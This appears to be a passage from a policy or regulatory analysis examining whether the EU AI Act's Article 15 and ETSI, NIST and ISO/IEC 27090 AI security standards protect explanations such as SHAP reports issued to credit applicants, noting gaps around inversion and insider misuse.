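Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be protected against poisoning, adversarial examples and breaches of confidentiality, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. These systems must also withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs. The article does not name explanations, but it might cover both tampering with them and a competitor's use of them to copy a model, since an explanation is arguably an output and such copying arguably breaches confidentiality. The duty to withstand third parties does not cover a lender that falsifies its own explanations, because the lender is not a third party.

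The Digital Omnibus has postponed Article 15 and the other high-risk duties for credit scoring until December 2027. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. find shortcomings in the article's robustness and cybersecurity provisions and aim to inform the technical standards that will spell out those provisions. The standards could settle whether "outputs" includes explanations.

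ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, mentions explainable outputs only as a way to help people oversee a system. It does not list explanations among the things to protect or the routes an attacker might take, but several of its general rules would still cover explanations. Developers who offer outside access must limit attacks through it, for example by capping the rate of requests. They must also publish hashes of the model components they share, and operators must log what users and the system do. The standard recommends, but does not require, that developers check that outputs do not let users reverse engineer the model or its training data.

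That advice does not protect the refused applicant, because it covers only secrets about the model and the training data. ETSI likewise defines model inversion as an attack on training data. The applicant's record was never used for training, so neither the advice nor the definition covers a thief who reconstructs her application from a stolen SHAP report. ETSI's separate duty to protect sensitive data from unauthorised access could cover the report, provided the lender recognises it as sensitive.

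In its 2025 taxonomy, NIST treats explainability as a defensive tool, citing NeuronInspect, which uses explanation methods to find features that differ between clean and backdoored models. The taxonomy's sections on data reconstruction, membership inference and property inference describe attacks that use a model's parameters or predictions, but do not mention explanations as another source of information for attackers. A lender that follows those sections could thoroughly test its predictions for these attacks without testing the explanations in its letters.

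ISO/IEC 27090, an international guide to security threats against AI systems, came out in October 2026. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), an independent commentary, lists poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model inversion, model theft and prompt injection among the guide's main subjects. The list doesn't include explanations, but it is incomplete, and the guide may discuss them under one of these attacks. According to the commentary, the guide mainly covers deliberate attacks that worry a system's owner and largely leaves out insiders. If so, it would help the lender against a competitor but give the applicant little protection from a dishonest lender or a careless developer.

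A lender can close part of this gap under ETSI's existing rules. The standard requires a full asset inventory, and the lender can include the explainer, its reference file and every stored report. The standard also requires a new threat analysis whenever someone adds a setting or configuration option, and switching on explanations is such a change.
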